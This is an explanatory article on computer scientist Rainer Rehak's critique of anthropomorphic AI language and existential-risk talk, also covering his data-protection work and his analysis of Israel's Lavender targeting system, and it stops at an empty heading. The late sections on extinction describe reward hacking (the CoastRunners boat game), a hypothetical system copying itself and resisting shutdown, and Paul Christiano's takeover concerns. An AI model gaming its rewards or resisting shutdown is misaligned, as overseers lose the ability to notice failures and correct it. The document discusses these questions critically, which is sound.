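# Rainer Rehak's critique of AI hype and existential-risk narratives

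## Who Rainer Rehak is, and his work on data protection and military AI

Rainer Rehak is a computer scientist in Berlin who studies what organisations do to people with the help of computers. Since 2021 he has also criticised how politicians, companies and journalists talk about artificial intelligence (AI). In his view, AI systems are tools that organisations run for their own purposes, and talk of machines that think or act by themselves draws attention away from those organisations. He believes neither the promise that AI will save humanity nor the warning that it will wipe humanity out.

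Rehak studied computer science and philosophy in Berlin and Hong Kong. According to his staff profile, the Weizenbaum Institute's *Rainer Rehak*, he works there in a research group on digitalisation, sustainability and participation, and is an associated researcher at the Berlin Social Science Center. The institute says he appears as an expert witness before parliaments and courts, including the German Bundestag and the Constitutional Court. His doctoral work at the Technical University of Berlin dealt with IT security and "societal data protection". Bits & Bäume's *Rainer Rehak* (2026), a speaker profile from a conference series he helped start, lists the doctorate as complete.

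He also co-chairs FIfF (Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung), a German association of computing professionals that works on peace, surveillance and data protection. Its members range from IT technicians to professors of theoretical computer science, and it publishes a quarterly journal. Rehak wrote much of his work on data protection and war with other FIfF members, so his opinion is sometimes hard to separate from the group's.

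### ELIZA and the basic terms

In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) describes ELIZA, a chat program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by inserting the user's own words into prepared questions ("Do you enjoy being X?") or falling back on a stock line such as "Please go on." Weizenbaum wanted to show how easily a program can simulate understanding. To his astonishment, people, including professionals, credited it with empathy and a personality, and he became one of the fiercest critics of exaggerated faith in computers. The tendency to attribute human qualities to a program that imitates human expression well enough is now called the "ELIZA effect", and Rehak thinks much of the present debate suffers from it.

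Rehak divides AI into two kinds. Developers build domain-specific AI for a limited range of tasks. A program that runs the cooling of a data centre, for example, cannot put together a music playlist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do the full range of human mental work, and his definition also includes motivation, consciousness and emotions. He holds that no such system exists and that every present system is domain-specific, including the language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT. A language model is a program, configured on very large amounts of text, that picks a likely next word, adds it to the input and repeats the step until it has an answer.

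Rehak's definition of AGI is strict enough to exclude a machine that did every intellectual job a person can do but felt nothing. Anyone who defines AGI by ability alone would count that machine as AGI.

The terms "existential risk" and "longtermism" come from the people Rehak argues against. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists tend to give existential risks great weight because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Rehak would rather discuss acute problems, and he has closely studied two of them, surveillance and war.

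### Data protection as a limit on organisations

Rehak and his FIfF co-authors use "data protection" to mean more than keeping records secret, which is how most people understand it. An organisation that holds data about people can sort them, refuse them things and steer what they do, even if its database is perfectly secure. Bock, Kühne and colleagues (2020), in *Die Grenze der App ist nicht die Grenze der Verarbeitung*, a FIfF text that Rehak co-signed, therefore argue that data protection, not privacy, guarantees all fundamental rights in the digital age. If they are right, a risk analysis has to start with the organisation that runs the processing and only then consider outside attackers.

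In early 2020, governments across Europe wanted a phone app that would warn people who had been near someone infected with the coronavirus. European law requires whoever is responsible for risky data processing to carry out a data protection impact assessment first. Bock, Kühne and colleagues (2020), in *Data Protection Impact Assessment for the Corona App*, describe this as a structured analysis that identifies in advance how the processing could affect people's fundamental rights. Six FIfF members, including Rehak, wrote their own assessment for the German app without waiting for the government's. They came together at the beginning of April and published the first version, *Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung für die Corona-App* (2020), on 14 April, two months before the app was released.

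The group used a standard model that Germany's federal and state data protection authorities have recommended since 2018. They examined the data that the app would produce, the IT systems involved and the procedures around them, and looked for safeguards against each risk. The title of their article states the main idea, that the boundary of the app is not the boundary of the processing. The program a user sees on a phone depends on servers and on people who decide what to do with the data and can change their minds later. The group addressed its recommendations to these people, who are legally responsible. According to FIfF, it also pointed out that an assessment can conclude that nobody should run the planned processing at all.

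The group publicly demanded that such assessments always be published. Co-author Jörg Pohle said this would let society discuss the risks in an informed way and put pressure on those responsible. The official assessment, by the companies T-Systems and SAP, appeared on 15 June 2020, one day before the app was released, which left almost no time for such a discussion.

Two weeks later, the same six authors published their *Analyse und konstruktive Kritik* (2020) of the official document. They credited the project team for its work but found fundamental weaknesses. In a shorter article, *Kritik an offizieller Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung für die Corona-Warn-App* (2020), they insisted that an assessment has to cover the servers, applications and infrastructure as well as the app, and that, contrary to a common opinion of the time, open source code is far from enough. Anyone could read the app's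 code to check what it did on the phone, but published code cannot bind the operator of a server.

Rehak likewise describes AI as a human-directed tool that society must govern, and he directs complaints to the organisations that program, buy or deploy it. He argues that a chatbot that produces a falsehood has not lied, because lying requires knowing the truth. The company that runs the chatbot may well know the truth, so any claim should go to the company. He also wants people to state which technology they mean before they argue about it. He uses "Zeitgeist AI" for the loose sense of the term, which can cover anything from statistics to the internet, so a rule about "AI" in that sense would not specify what it regulates. He cites a 2022 German report that found many "AI-based" projects in public administration running on conventional software.

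Rehak's principle gives a regulator a clear place to start, but it works best where one organisation both builds and runs a system. Where a developer, a cloud provider and a customer each control a part, responsibility has to be divided among them, and a court cannot use the principle to work out their shares. This is a practical problem in the case he has focused on most since 2024.

### Lavender

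On 3 April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call about Lavender, a system the Israeli military was using in Gaza. On 29 April FIfF and two German peace groups responded with a joint statement, FIfF's *Targeted ? Killing* (2024). The English version, the Berliner Gazette's *The Myth of 'Targeted Killing'*, lists Rehak as FIfF's representative among the four people responsible for the text. The news site netzpolitik.org introduces him as one of the statement's writers in *Schlagwort: Autonome Waffen*.

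According to the witnesses Abraham interviewed, Lavender worked roughly as follows. The military collected data on the people of Gaza and on known members of Hamas. Software looked for patterns among the Hamas members and scored other people by how closely they matched. Those with a high enough score went on a list of people to kill. A second system, Where's Daddy?, tracked them until they entered their homes, and the air force then bombed the house, usually at night and with the family inside. The soldiers said the military attacked homes because targets were easier to find there. A third system, Gospel, marked buildings.

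The witnesses also said that intelligence officers checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that about 90 percent had been marked correctly, a rate the army accepted. Those wrongly marked included relatives and neighbours of militants, police officers, civil defence workers, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. According to the witnesses, the army would tolerate 5 to 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking target and more than 100 for a senior commander.

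FIfF writes that up to 37,000 people came under suspicion on some days. The Lieber Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, takes the same investigation to mean at least 37,000 recommendations over the first six weeks. The difference affects any estimate of how many people were listed by mistake. If the 10 percent error rate held across a single list of 37,000, the estimate would be 3,700 people. This is not an estimate of deaths, because being put on the list is a step before an air strike.

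The 10 percent is also hard to trust because the army reportedly changed the system after officers measured the rate, which makes the allegation worse. The officers used one sample and a method that FIfF calls unknown. According to the statement, the army then widened the data from which the software learned, adding rank-and-file members and employees of the civil administration. Rehak later added that officers could move the threshold. The *Bericht* (2026) of the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, on a talk he gave to this data protection association in May 2026, records his account of days on which the system at first found no enemies, so officers lowered the required score to let the strikes go ahead. A lower threshold normally lets in more false matches, so the 90 percent, even if the officers measured it well, describes a setting that the army did not keep.

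FIfF and its partners demanded that states outlaw "targeted killing" supported by such systems as a war crime. They argued that Lavender ultimately works like a large, imprecise bomb, that soldiers cannot transfer responsibility for killing to a machine, and that whoever orders its use makes the basic ethical decision.

The joint text differs in places from Rehak's own later work, however. It describes drones and systems like Lavender as more than tools, with a purpose inscribed in them, and adds that not even specialists can explain the inner workings of deep learning. In his own paper a year later, Rehak calls AI systems complex tools whose purposes people set from outside. In the 2026 talk, he treated the debate about "black box AI" as a distraction because he saw responsibility as lying higher up, with politicians, the military leadership and the companies involved. The later position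 is more consistent. A commander could excuse himself by saying that nobody can explain the machine, but not if officers choose the score, the permitted number of dead and the type of bomb.

In October 2024, Rehak and Christian Heck, who had also represented the joint statement, proposed the image of a "dirty bomb" for AI-based targeting in *The Myth of “Targeted Killing”*. They used it to ask about responsibility across the military hierarchy, beyond the individuals on the battlefield. They named Abraham's article as their empirical basis, and much of the argument still rests on his witnesses, although Rehak has since pointed to internal documents too. In December 2025, he told the Chaos Communication Congress, a large hackers' meeting, why IT professionals should speak up about these systems.

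By May 2026 he was applying data protection theory to the whole procedure. The Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz reports that he assessed it against principles such as purpose limitation, which lets an organisation use data only for its declared purpose. He argued that a system whose threshold drops when the list is too short serves a quota, whatever its declared purpose. He also noted that the army used cheaper, less precise bombs on low-ranking targets, although it permitted fewer civilian deaths in those strikes and precision would have mattered most there. A person still had to approve each target, but often had only about 20 seconds to do so. He and the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock compared the procedure with international humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions, and weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Their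 paper, *Automating civilian harm*, was due at a computing conference in Montreal in June 2026.

The Israeli military rejects this picture. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of state surveillance systems, cites an official statement that analysts verify that each target meets the criteria of international law and internal directives. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel maintains that a human operator must always approve a lethal action, and has played down the system as a glorified Excel sheet.

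Rehak could accept the comparison with Excel, since he too thinks that people make too much of the machine. The military finds it reassuring that a modest tool is in the hands of trained analysts, whereas Rehak concludes that the analysts' superiors are directly responsible for the deaths. Both sides agree that a human approved the strikes, but they disagree on whether 20 seconds of attention amounts to a review, which only records of actual decisions could settle.

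Outside observers have mostly agreed with critics of the practice, but have not gone as far as Rehak. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence suggests the military used AI mainly for speed rather than accuracy. Its author had at first thought Gospel played a more limited role, and the reports on Lavender challenged many of his assumptions. Human Rights Watch (2024) regards Lavender's ratings as problematic and risky. Its researchers had their own material, including personal data of Gaza residents that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake.

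In *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, Rehak (2026) makes a much stronger claim than before, that the phrase "AI-enabled targeted killing" is misleading because it conceals the real goal of such systems, which he takes to be civilian harm. The published testimony shows that officers expected civilian deaths, estimated how many there would be and went ahead, but it does not by itself show that they wanted those deaths. Rehak argues that they did from the pattern of destroyed homes and high-rises, which put whole families and neighbourhoods under pressure, and he has asked whether this should be called state terror. The law of war treats an attack aimed at civilians differently from one that kills too many of them in pursuit of a military target, though both can be crimes. FIfF's 2024 demand does not depend on showing that civilian harm was the goal.

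In an article on the military-industrial complex, Rehak's colleague Hans-Jörg Kreowski argues that generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text or images, raises the general danger of war because it offers each side the prospect of superiority over the other. The article appeared in the September 2025 issue of FIfF's journal, which also reprinted Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* (FIfF, 2025). Rehak's work on Lavender does not rely on Kreowski's prediction about states and arms races, or provide evidence for it.

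### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 without producing a treaty. A group of governmental experts has been working on a text, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Netzpolitik.org called the talks perhaps the last chance to ban automated killing.

Even a binding text might not cover Lavender. The military insists that a human approves every strike, so it can deny that the system is autonomous. Rehak would have to agree on that point, because he objects to calling any machine "autonomous" if people set its goals. Fortune (2024), reporting on the Lavender investigation, noted that much of the coverage of experts' warnings about AI in war had focused on Terminator-style weapons. FIfF and its partners directed their demand at the practice of killing people from lists drawn up by software, and a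 ban in those terms would apply no matter how many officers had signed the list.

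## The 2021 argument against describing machines in human terms

Rehak objected to the word "autonomous" in *The Language Labyrinth* (2021), three years before he wrote about Lavender. The chapter covers words that people normally apply to each other, such as "learning", "remembering", "deciding" and "understanding". He argues that these words suggest abilities computers do not have, which leads politicians and managers to give them sensitive tasks.

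Rehak does not object to specialists using these words among themselves. When one engineer tells another that a network is learning, both know that she means a numerical adjustment. Other sciences also give everyday words technical meanings, and these can be opposites. Computer scientists call a system transparent when users do not notice it, while political scientists call it transparent when the public can see into it. He sees a problem when people outside a field hear its terms without the definitions, because people buy and permit technology based on what they assume it does. A press office writes that a system learns, a journalist repeats it, and a minister who reads the article thinks of a pupil. If she believes that the system can understand or interpret cases, she may use it for welfare benefits, schools or courts, and companies will be eager to sell it to her.

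Rehak thinks carelessness is only part of the reason these metaphors spread. Some people spread them because they believe them, some because they profit from them, and some for both reasons. He worries more about people who wrongly think they understand computers than about people who know they don't.

### A simple program with a complex configuration

To show how poorly the everyday meanings fit, Rehak explains how an artificial neural network works. Its smallest unit, an artificial neuron, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and passes on a signal if the sum exceeds a threshold. Engineers arrange the neurons in layers, each of which passes its outputs to the next. In image recognition, the first layer receives the colour values of the pixels, and the last gives a probability for each object on a fixed list. The engineers run the network on many labelled examples and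 adjust the weights slightly at each step until the results are good enough. The equations are simple, and the network's abilities come from the values of the weights and thresholds. Rehak therefore calls such networks simple programs with a very complex configuration file, and prefers "configuring" to "training".

This is right about where the abilities come from, but a person can normally write and read a configuration file, and nobody chooses the weights of a large network one by one. In *Inceptionism*, Google's engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) admitted that they understood surprisingly little of why certain models worked. "Configuration" can therefore also mislead, by suggesting more control than the makers have.

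His figures on size were also wrong. He compared the brain, with some 100 billion neurons and 7,000 connections per neuron, to artificial networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons and tens or hundreds of connections each. Such a network would have about ten million connections at most, while OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. The brain still had far more, about 700 trillion connections by his numbers. But he also saw no sign that the gap would change soon, although it had been shrinking quickly for years.

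His main argument, however, rests on a distinction between behaviour and action rather than on size. He cites the philosopher John Searle for this distinction. Behaviour is observable movement, whereas an action also involves things like intention, meaning and consciousness. Lifting an arm to fit a car door is an action when a worker does it, but only behaviour when a robot arm makes the same movement. Similarly, a pupil may get bored and decide to learn something else, but a network never refuses its training data.

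In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak developed this into a list of conditions for agency: an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. AI systems fail the first condition because people set their purposes. A chatbot gives different answers to the same question because developers have built in random parameters, and makers and operators correct a system that does not serve its purpose, as they would any tool. He treats autonomy in the same way. Engineers first used the word for machines that, unlike a conveyor belt, had some flexibility about means, while people still set the goals and rules. He would call a driverless car "automated" rather than autonomous. He therefore thinks complaints about a system should be directed at the organisations behind it.

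That view holds up better than the argument he gives for it. In the same paper, Rehak compares the questions raised by AI to those that arose when organisations began to use cement, differential equations or sniffer dogs. A dog has intentions and can disobey, but a police force that uses one in a search is still responsible for what the dog does. An AI system's operator would likewise still be responsible even if researchers showed that the system had goals of its own.

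### Deep Dream and Autopilot

Rehak's first case is Deep Dream, a Google image program from 2015. Mordvintsev and colleagues started with an image of random noise and changed it little by little so that a network for classifying photographs would give it a higher score for a label such as "banana". They also required neighbouring pixels to be related, as they are in real photographs, and a picture of bananas emerged. When they started with an image of clouds and amplified whatever the network detected, animals appeared, because they had trained it mostly on pictures of animals.

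Rehak objects to the name and to phrases like "Inside an artificial brain". He complains that Google's texts describe the network as making decisions, interpreting pictures and learning like a child. Because the texts explain little, he presumes they were mainly marketing. He writes that the terms then spread to politicians' briefings, think-tank papers and management magazines. He does not name any briefing or paper where this happened, so he only asserts the most important step in his mechanism here.

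Google's post does contain some of this language, but its comparison with children is about seeing shapes in clouds, not about learning. The post also explains more than Rehak allows. When the engineers produced pictures of dumbbells, each one included a muscular arm, and they suspected that the network had never been given a photograph of a dumbbell on its own. They introduced the pictures as what the network "thought dumbbells looked like", wording that makes the fault easy to understand. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) recounts how Google researchers continued this work for years and showed what individual neurons in a network do. Such results make it hard to accept Rehak's later claim that AI systems have no internal representations, unless he means only conscious ones.

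The second case has held up better. In May 2018 a Tesla hit a parked, empty police car in Laguna Beach, California. According to The Weather Network's *Tesla in autopilot mode crashes into police car* (2018), the driver told investigators that the car was in "Autopilot" mode, and Tesla replied that it continuously reminds drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Rehak notes that the name covered lane assistance, collision avoidance, automatic headlights and similar functions, which together do not make a car drive itself. He argues that very few people would have expected a self-driving car if Tesla had called it "assisted driving". One crash cannot prove this, because a driver may know what a feature does and still be careless.

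Seven years later, California's motor vehicle authority took a similar view of the name. It announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and unlawful descriptions of driver assistance. The judge saw a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). This fits Rehak's view that companies choose some metaphors on purpose. Tesla dropped the name from its California marketing but went to court to reverse the ruling, heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports. The case also involved an explicit promise of trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", so it does not show the effect of the name alone.

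### The replacement vocabulary

Rehak accepts that scientists will not give up their established terms, but he asks them and journalists to change their wording in interdisciplinary work, science reporting and political hearings. He suggests avoiding three kinds of words: technical terms whose everyday meaning goes far beyond the technical function, such as "recognition", "memory" and "training"; human words that are not technical terms, such as "thinking" and "deciding"; and terms that popular science, the media and science fiction have given a different meaning, such as "intelligent machine", "self-improving" and "autopilot".

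| Usual word | Rehak's replacement |
|---|---|
| learning | changing or improving configuration |
| remembering | implicitly stored in configuration |
| recognition | detection |
| intelligent | automated |
| action | movement or response |
| decision, judgement | calculation |
| communication | indication or signalling |
| agency, autonomy | none; drop the word |

Computer scientists have made such proposals for half a century. Bender and Inie (2026) recall in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that Drew McDermott criticised colleagues in 1976 for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to use "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something.

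"The AI decided to refuse her benefit claim" could be reworded as "The automated system calculated a refusal of her benefit claim." The odd wording is a useful reminder that a calculation produces a number, and that somebody must have made the rule that turns the number into a refusal. Rehak also wants the organisations named, so the sentence might become "The benefits office refused her claim because a program, which a contractor had configured on earlier cases, gave it a score below the office's minimum." The claimant would then know whose refusal to appeal against, and she could ask about the earlier cases and the minimum score.

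But the new sentence is three times as long, and a claimant or reporter often cannot find out about the contractor or the score. It also loses the fact, conveyed by "the AI decided", that no official considered the case. "The benefits office refused" suggests that one did. This matters legally in the European Union, where people have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. A careful writer would have to add that no official reviewed the result.

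Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) has a better rule for such cases, which is to say that systems "score" or "rank" and to use "decide" only for the human or institutional act that has legal or material effects. Replacing "decision" with "calculation", as Rehak does, can remove the office's decision from the sentence along with the machine's, which is the opposite of what he wants.

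### Transhumanism

Rehak extends the argument to transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human beings. He says they also reverse the metaphor, describing people as machines whose "operating system" needs an update. "Enhancement" then means remembering more, thinking faster and living longer, which is how a technologist would imagine an improvement. Rehak replies that people disagree about what makes a life better. Immortality, for example, does not enhance someone who does not want to live forever. He calls the competing sets of views "regimes of enhancement".

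This is a fair objection to anyone who presents a longer life or a better memory as an improvement for everybody. It has less force against the many transhumanists who defend enhancement as each person's free choice. It also does not follow from the argument about machine language, since someone could describe computers as Rehak recommends and still want to live for 500 years. He also links these wishes to neoliberal ideas of competition and masculine fantasies of control, but such motives would not show that the wishes are mistaken.

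### Whether the wording changes trust or blame

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested an assumption behind this kind of criticism, that human-like wording changes how people see AI. They cite Rehak among the critics. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like wording. In the human-like version, for instance, nobody fully understands how the models "think", while in the other nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI, including whether the user, the developer or deployer, or the AI system itself was most responsible for a harm. The analysis covered 815 people, 97 of whom read a separate set of texts warning of catastrophic risks from AI.

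The human-like wording made almost no difference. With both technologies combined, the data favoured "no effect" on every outcome except one, which was inconclusive. The result on blame is the hardest to reconcile with Rehak's argument. The plainer text on recommendation systems stated that companies use these systems to influence people, much as he recommends, but readers still did not shift responsibility towards the developer or deployer. The warning texts, by contrast, made people more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing.

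Hou and colleagues included the warnings to check that one reading session could change opinions at all. The warnings did change some opinions, but on the responsibility of users or developers the data again favoured no change. The experiment therefore does not show that its blame questions could have detected a shift. It also measured immediate effects on members of the public, none of whom had to buy anything, while Rehak is concerned with officials and managers who hear the same words for years. His mechanism could still be true, but he needs evidence from actual purchasing decisions, which he has not provided.

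Similarly, Hou and colleagues report that an earlier 2024 experiment, which Inie and Bender ran with two co-authors, found no overall effect of human-like descriptions on trust. Bender and Inie nevertheless wrote in 2026 that such language promotes misplaced trust.

There is better evidence that a product's design affects how much people trust it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 115 people take part in more than 2,000 interactions with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth, competence and the chatbot's apparent grasp of the user's feelings all predicted trust. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) describes an older experiment in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had human-like features. If these results hold generally, a company increases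 trust in its chatbot more by making it friendly than a journalist does by writing that it "thinks", and a rule about wording would not address the larger cause.

Companies may still use the language of agency to deflect blame. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, point out that companies may have an incentive to convince the public that their models are "agentic", because accountability could then shift from the firm to an opaque network. That is a reason to watch what companies tell courts and regulators, even if newspaper readers are hard to sway.

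### What "goal" and "plan" are good for

Critics of Rehak's vocabulary can also reply that some of the words he rejects are useful. According to *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a person can give an AI system an end goal and some constraints and leave it to develop the means. A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination but not each turn, and the car has to avoid accidents without time to consult anyone. The paper also notes that this autonomy reduces human control and creates risks.

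Rehak would agree with most of this description, since he too says that people set the goals and the system has some freedom over the means. But he rejects the word for that freedom. A safety inspector needs to know how much each machine can vary what it does, and "automated" applies equally to the taxi and to a conveyor belt. "Autonomy" could describe this variation if the writer specified what the autonomy covers and what its limits are. Rehak himself mentions a technical term of this kind, "contextual autonomous capability".

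Words like "goal" and "plan" also help with prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the practical way to predict a chess computer's moves is to assume that it wants to win and will choose good moves, an approach he called the "intentional stance". Someone who knows only that the machine performs calculations has an accurate description of it but cannot predict its next move. The intentional stance does not require the computer to be conscious or to deserve blame.

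Rehak remarks that a chess computer will never get up and change its profession. He is right, and anyone who took "wants to win" as a full account of its character might also wrongly expect it to be upset by a defeat. Assuming that the program wants to win helps predict its moves because engineers built and tested it to play chess. For a system with a wider range of tasks, users have to test how far describing it in terms of goals still gives correct predictions.

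## The argument against AI hype and predictions of extinction, 2023 to 2025

AI became a topic of wide public discussion soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later, in *Zwischen Macht und Mythos* ("Between Power and Myth"), an essay for the German sociology site Soziopolis, Rehak (2023) examined the stories that politicians, companies and journalists tell about AI. He asked what each story assumes, whether it fits the state of research and what political effects it has. In June 2025 he published a longer English version, *AI Narrative Breakdown*, at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. It has more examples and new sections, including one on "general purpose" systems, but the argument hardly changed.

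### "Zeitgeist AI" and "general purpose"

Rehak uses the name "Zeitgeist AI" for the loose use of the term "AI". He complains that people apply the term to climate models, traffic control and even systems for reserving a restaurant table. The label signals modernity but makes it impossible to discuss what a system does. Companies use it as loosely as politicians do. The German essay cites a 2019 news report that 40 percent of Europe's "AI startups" did not use AI.

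Rehak considers "general purpose" a misleading marketing term. He concedes that people can use a language model in any field, because it always returns some response, but only someone who knows the field can judge whether the response is any good. He accepts that the models can be useful for entertainment, artistic inspiration, help with programming and the mass production of spam, but he thinks this falls far short of "general purpose".

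This conflates how many kinds of task a system can attempt with how reliably it does them. A family doctor who often gets things wrong is still a generalist. As examples of narrow systems, Rehak writes that a chess program cannot generate images and that an image generator cannot carry out a regression analysis. But a chatbot can now write a program that runs the regression, and many can also produce images.

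Rehak has nevertheless kept the classification. *Unverhältnismäßige KI?* (2026), his written statement for the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, places all existing and even all conceivable systems, now including Anthropic's models, in the domain-specific category. He adds, correctly, that using language models for all sorts of tasks does not mean that they can do them all reliably, but this is again an argument about quality.

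### Form and knowledge

Rehak's most technical objection is to the idea that chatbots process knowledge. In an older, "symbolic" AI system, a programmer stores a fact explicitly, such as "Capital(Germany)=Berlin", and the program can look it up and combine it with other facts. A language model has no such entry. Its developers configure it on text until the words "capital", "Germany" and "Berlin" are statistically related, and it then continues a user's text with likely words.

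Rehak concludes that the meaning of the words cannot play a role in the system, and that truth is not a criterion for its answers and cannot easily become one. Strictly speaking, he says, a language model cannot even make mistakes, because its only purpose is to reproduce relations between words. He also sees no reason to be amazed that ChatGPT can "even" write a poem or an academic article, since such texts have a recognisable style and developers optimise such models for style. He describes the results as variations on a statistical average of the training texts.

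This explains well why a chatbot can invent a source and cite it in perfect academic format, but it covers only the first stage of how developers now make these models. In a later stage, they have the model make many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or programming tasks. They then adjust the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Correctness is therefore a criterion in training, at least where there is a reliable way to check it.

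Mathematics has some of the strictest checks, and AI has done very well there. In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The problems were new, and each answer had to be a complete written proof.

It is hard to see how a new proof of this kind could be a variation on an average text. Rehak could still deny that the model understands its proof, and a gold medal does not settle that. He could also say that mathematics is one domain, but the same language models also write software, translate and summarise, so their domain would have to be almost anything people can put into text or code. Calling a system "domain-specific" would then give a regulator very little information about what it cannot do.

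### Optimisation without politics

Rehak's argument against "apolitical optimisation" depends much less on what the models can do. Some advocates suggest that AI could end world hunger or improve government because it would find solutions free of ideology. Rehak replies with three cases. A factory can use AI to predict which machine part will fail, and hardly anyone will object to the goal or the method. A school can use it to help pupils learn more. Most people share that goal but disagree about how to teach and how much data a school should collect on children. A government may want AI to make "better" political decisions, but people disagree about what "better" means, so they don't even share a goal.

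An optimising program needs a measure of success that it can increase. Somebody has to choose this measure, and for hunger the choice involves debt relief, trade treaties, the redistribution of food and who pays for it all. Rehak calls the reasoning behind apolitical optimisation circular because its advocates expect the program to produce an agreement that they need before they can run it.

Rehak gives a good example from predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen. If the police counted the value of the damage as well as the type and location of past crimes, the software would mainly mark business districts and financial centres as crime hot spots. Leaving the damage out is also a choice, and software offers no neutral way to make it.

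Rehak's claim that people must settle the objective first no longer describes what the software requires, since a minister can now ask a language model for a plan to reduce hunger without defining any measure. The plan will still contain priorities, which come from the texts and ratings that the developer used and from the wording of her question. A company has therefore made part of the political choice, and she may not notice. This makes Rehak's claim more important as a demand on governments.

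### The case against extinction

Rehak gives extinction only a few lines. In both texts he says that people have been announcing an imminent AI revolution for 70 years, often with an apocalyptic undertone. Near the end he writes that we should expect neither salvation by a good AI nor extinction by an "uncontrollable, thus evil super-intelligence".

He aims these lines at two documents from 2023. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount that the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, called for a six-month pause in the training of AI systems and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. The pause letter did not cover all AI, only systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Soon afterwards the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco gathered signatures for a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Rehak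 cites both documents but does not discuss the reasons behind them. He never sets out his own reasons in order either, but the different parts of the paper add up to roughly this argument:

1. All existing AI systems are domain-specific tools.
2. Tools have no intentions of their own. Organisations set their purposes and correct them when they fail.
3. Only an AGI would have its own motivation, and there is no reliable evidence that anyone can build one on current computer architectures.
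4. Extinction by an uncontrollable AI is therefore not to be expected, and dramatic talk of "human versus machine" hides the companies and authorities that are responsible.

The support for the claim about AGI is weak. Rehak cites a news article in *Nature* about a dispute over a theory of consciousness, which has no direct bearing on whether a machine could outdo people at planning, research or hacking. The German essay cites works from 1972, 2020 and 2021, all older than ChatGPT, for the experts who doubt that a digital computer can have general intelligence. He also complains that the milestones for AGI keep moving, from beating the world chess champion to producing text, but one reason they move is that computers reached them.

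His definition of AGI requires consciousness, so he can be right that nobody will build one soon and still be wrong about the danger. A system without feelings or evil intent could find weaknesses in computer networks, copy itself and resist being switched off if its training had made such behaviour likely.

### Danger without intention

Rehak cites the crashes that high-frequency trading software caused in 2012 to show that surprising behaviour comes from complexity, randomness or error and does not prove that a system has intentions. This is a fair point about intentions, but the example also shows that software can cause financial losses without having any. Those who warn about AI mostly argue from what systems do rather than what they intend.

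A well-known example comes from *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and they assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the course, but the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Researchers call this "reward hacking", which means getting a good score without doing the task properly.

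None of this requires consciousness. It is also consistent with Rehak's view of responsibility, since a company that deploys such a program is answerable for what the program does. But it removes the comfort he draws from the word "tool", because organisations can only correct a failing system if they notice the failure, and anyone who looked only at the score would have thought this program had succeeded.

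Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, believes that an AI going round in circles in a video game is connected to one exterminating humanity, though the two are very far apart. In *My views on “doom”* (2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, but added that such numbers were imprecise and changed from day to day. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they may learn to game the grading. The estimate is one expert's judgement, not a measurement, and a takeover need not mean extinction. But the argument is about training, and Rehak's points about intention and consciousness do not address it.

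Rehak grants that people must keep the complexity and controllability of AI systems in view, but he says that suitable methods and regulatory measures have long existed and that the political will is missing. His own 2026 statement gives reason to doubt the claim about methods. In it he writes that it is hard to trace how a machine-learning system produces a particular result, and that this is being researched intensively. An inspector who cannot trace the results has to rely on tests, and the boat race shows that a system can score well and still fail.

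Outsiders could at least look for such failures if companies published their risk assessments, as Rehak and his FIfF colleagues demanded in 2020. This would be useful both to people who fear extinction and to those who worry only about ordinary negligence.

### A review of the extinction literature

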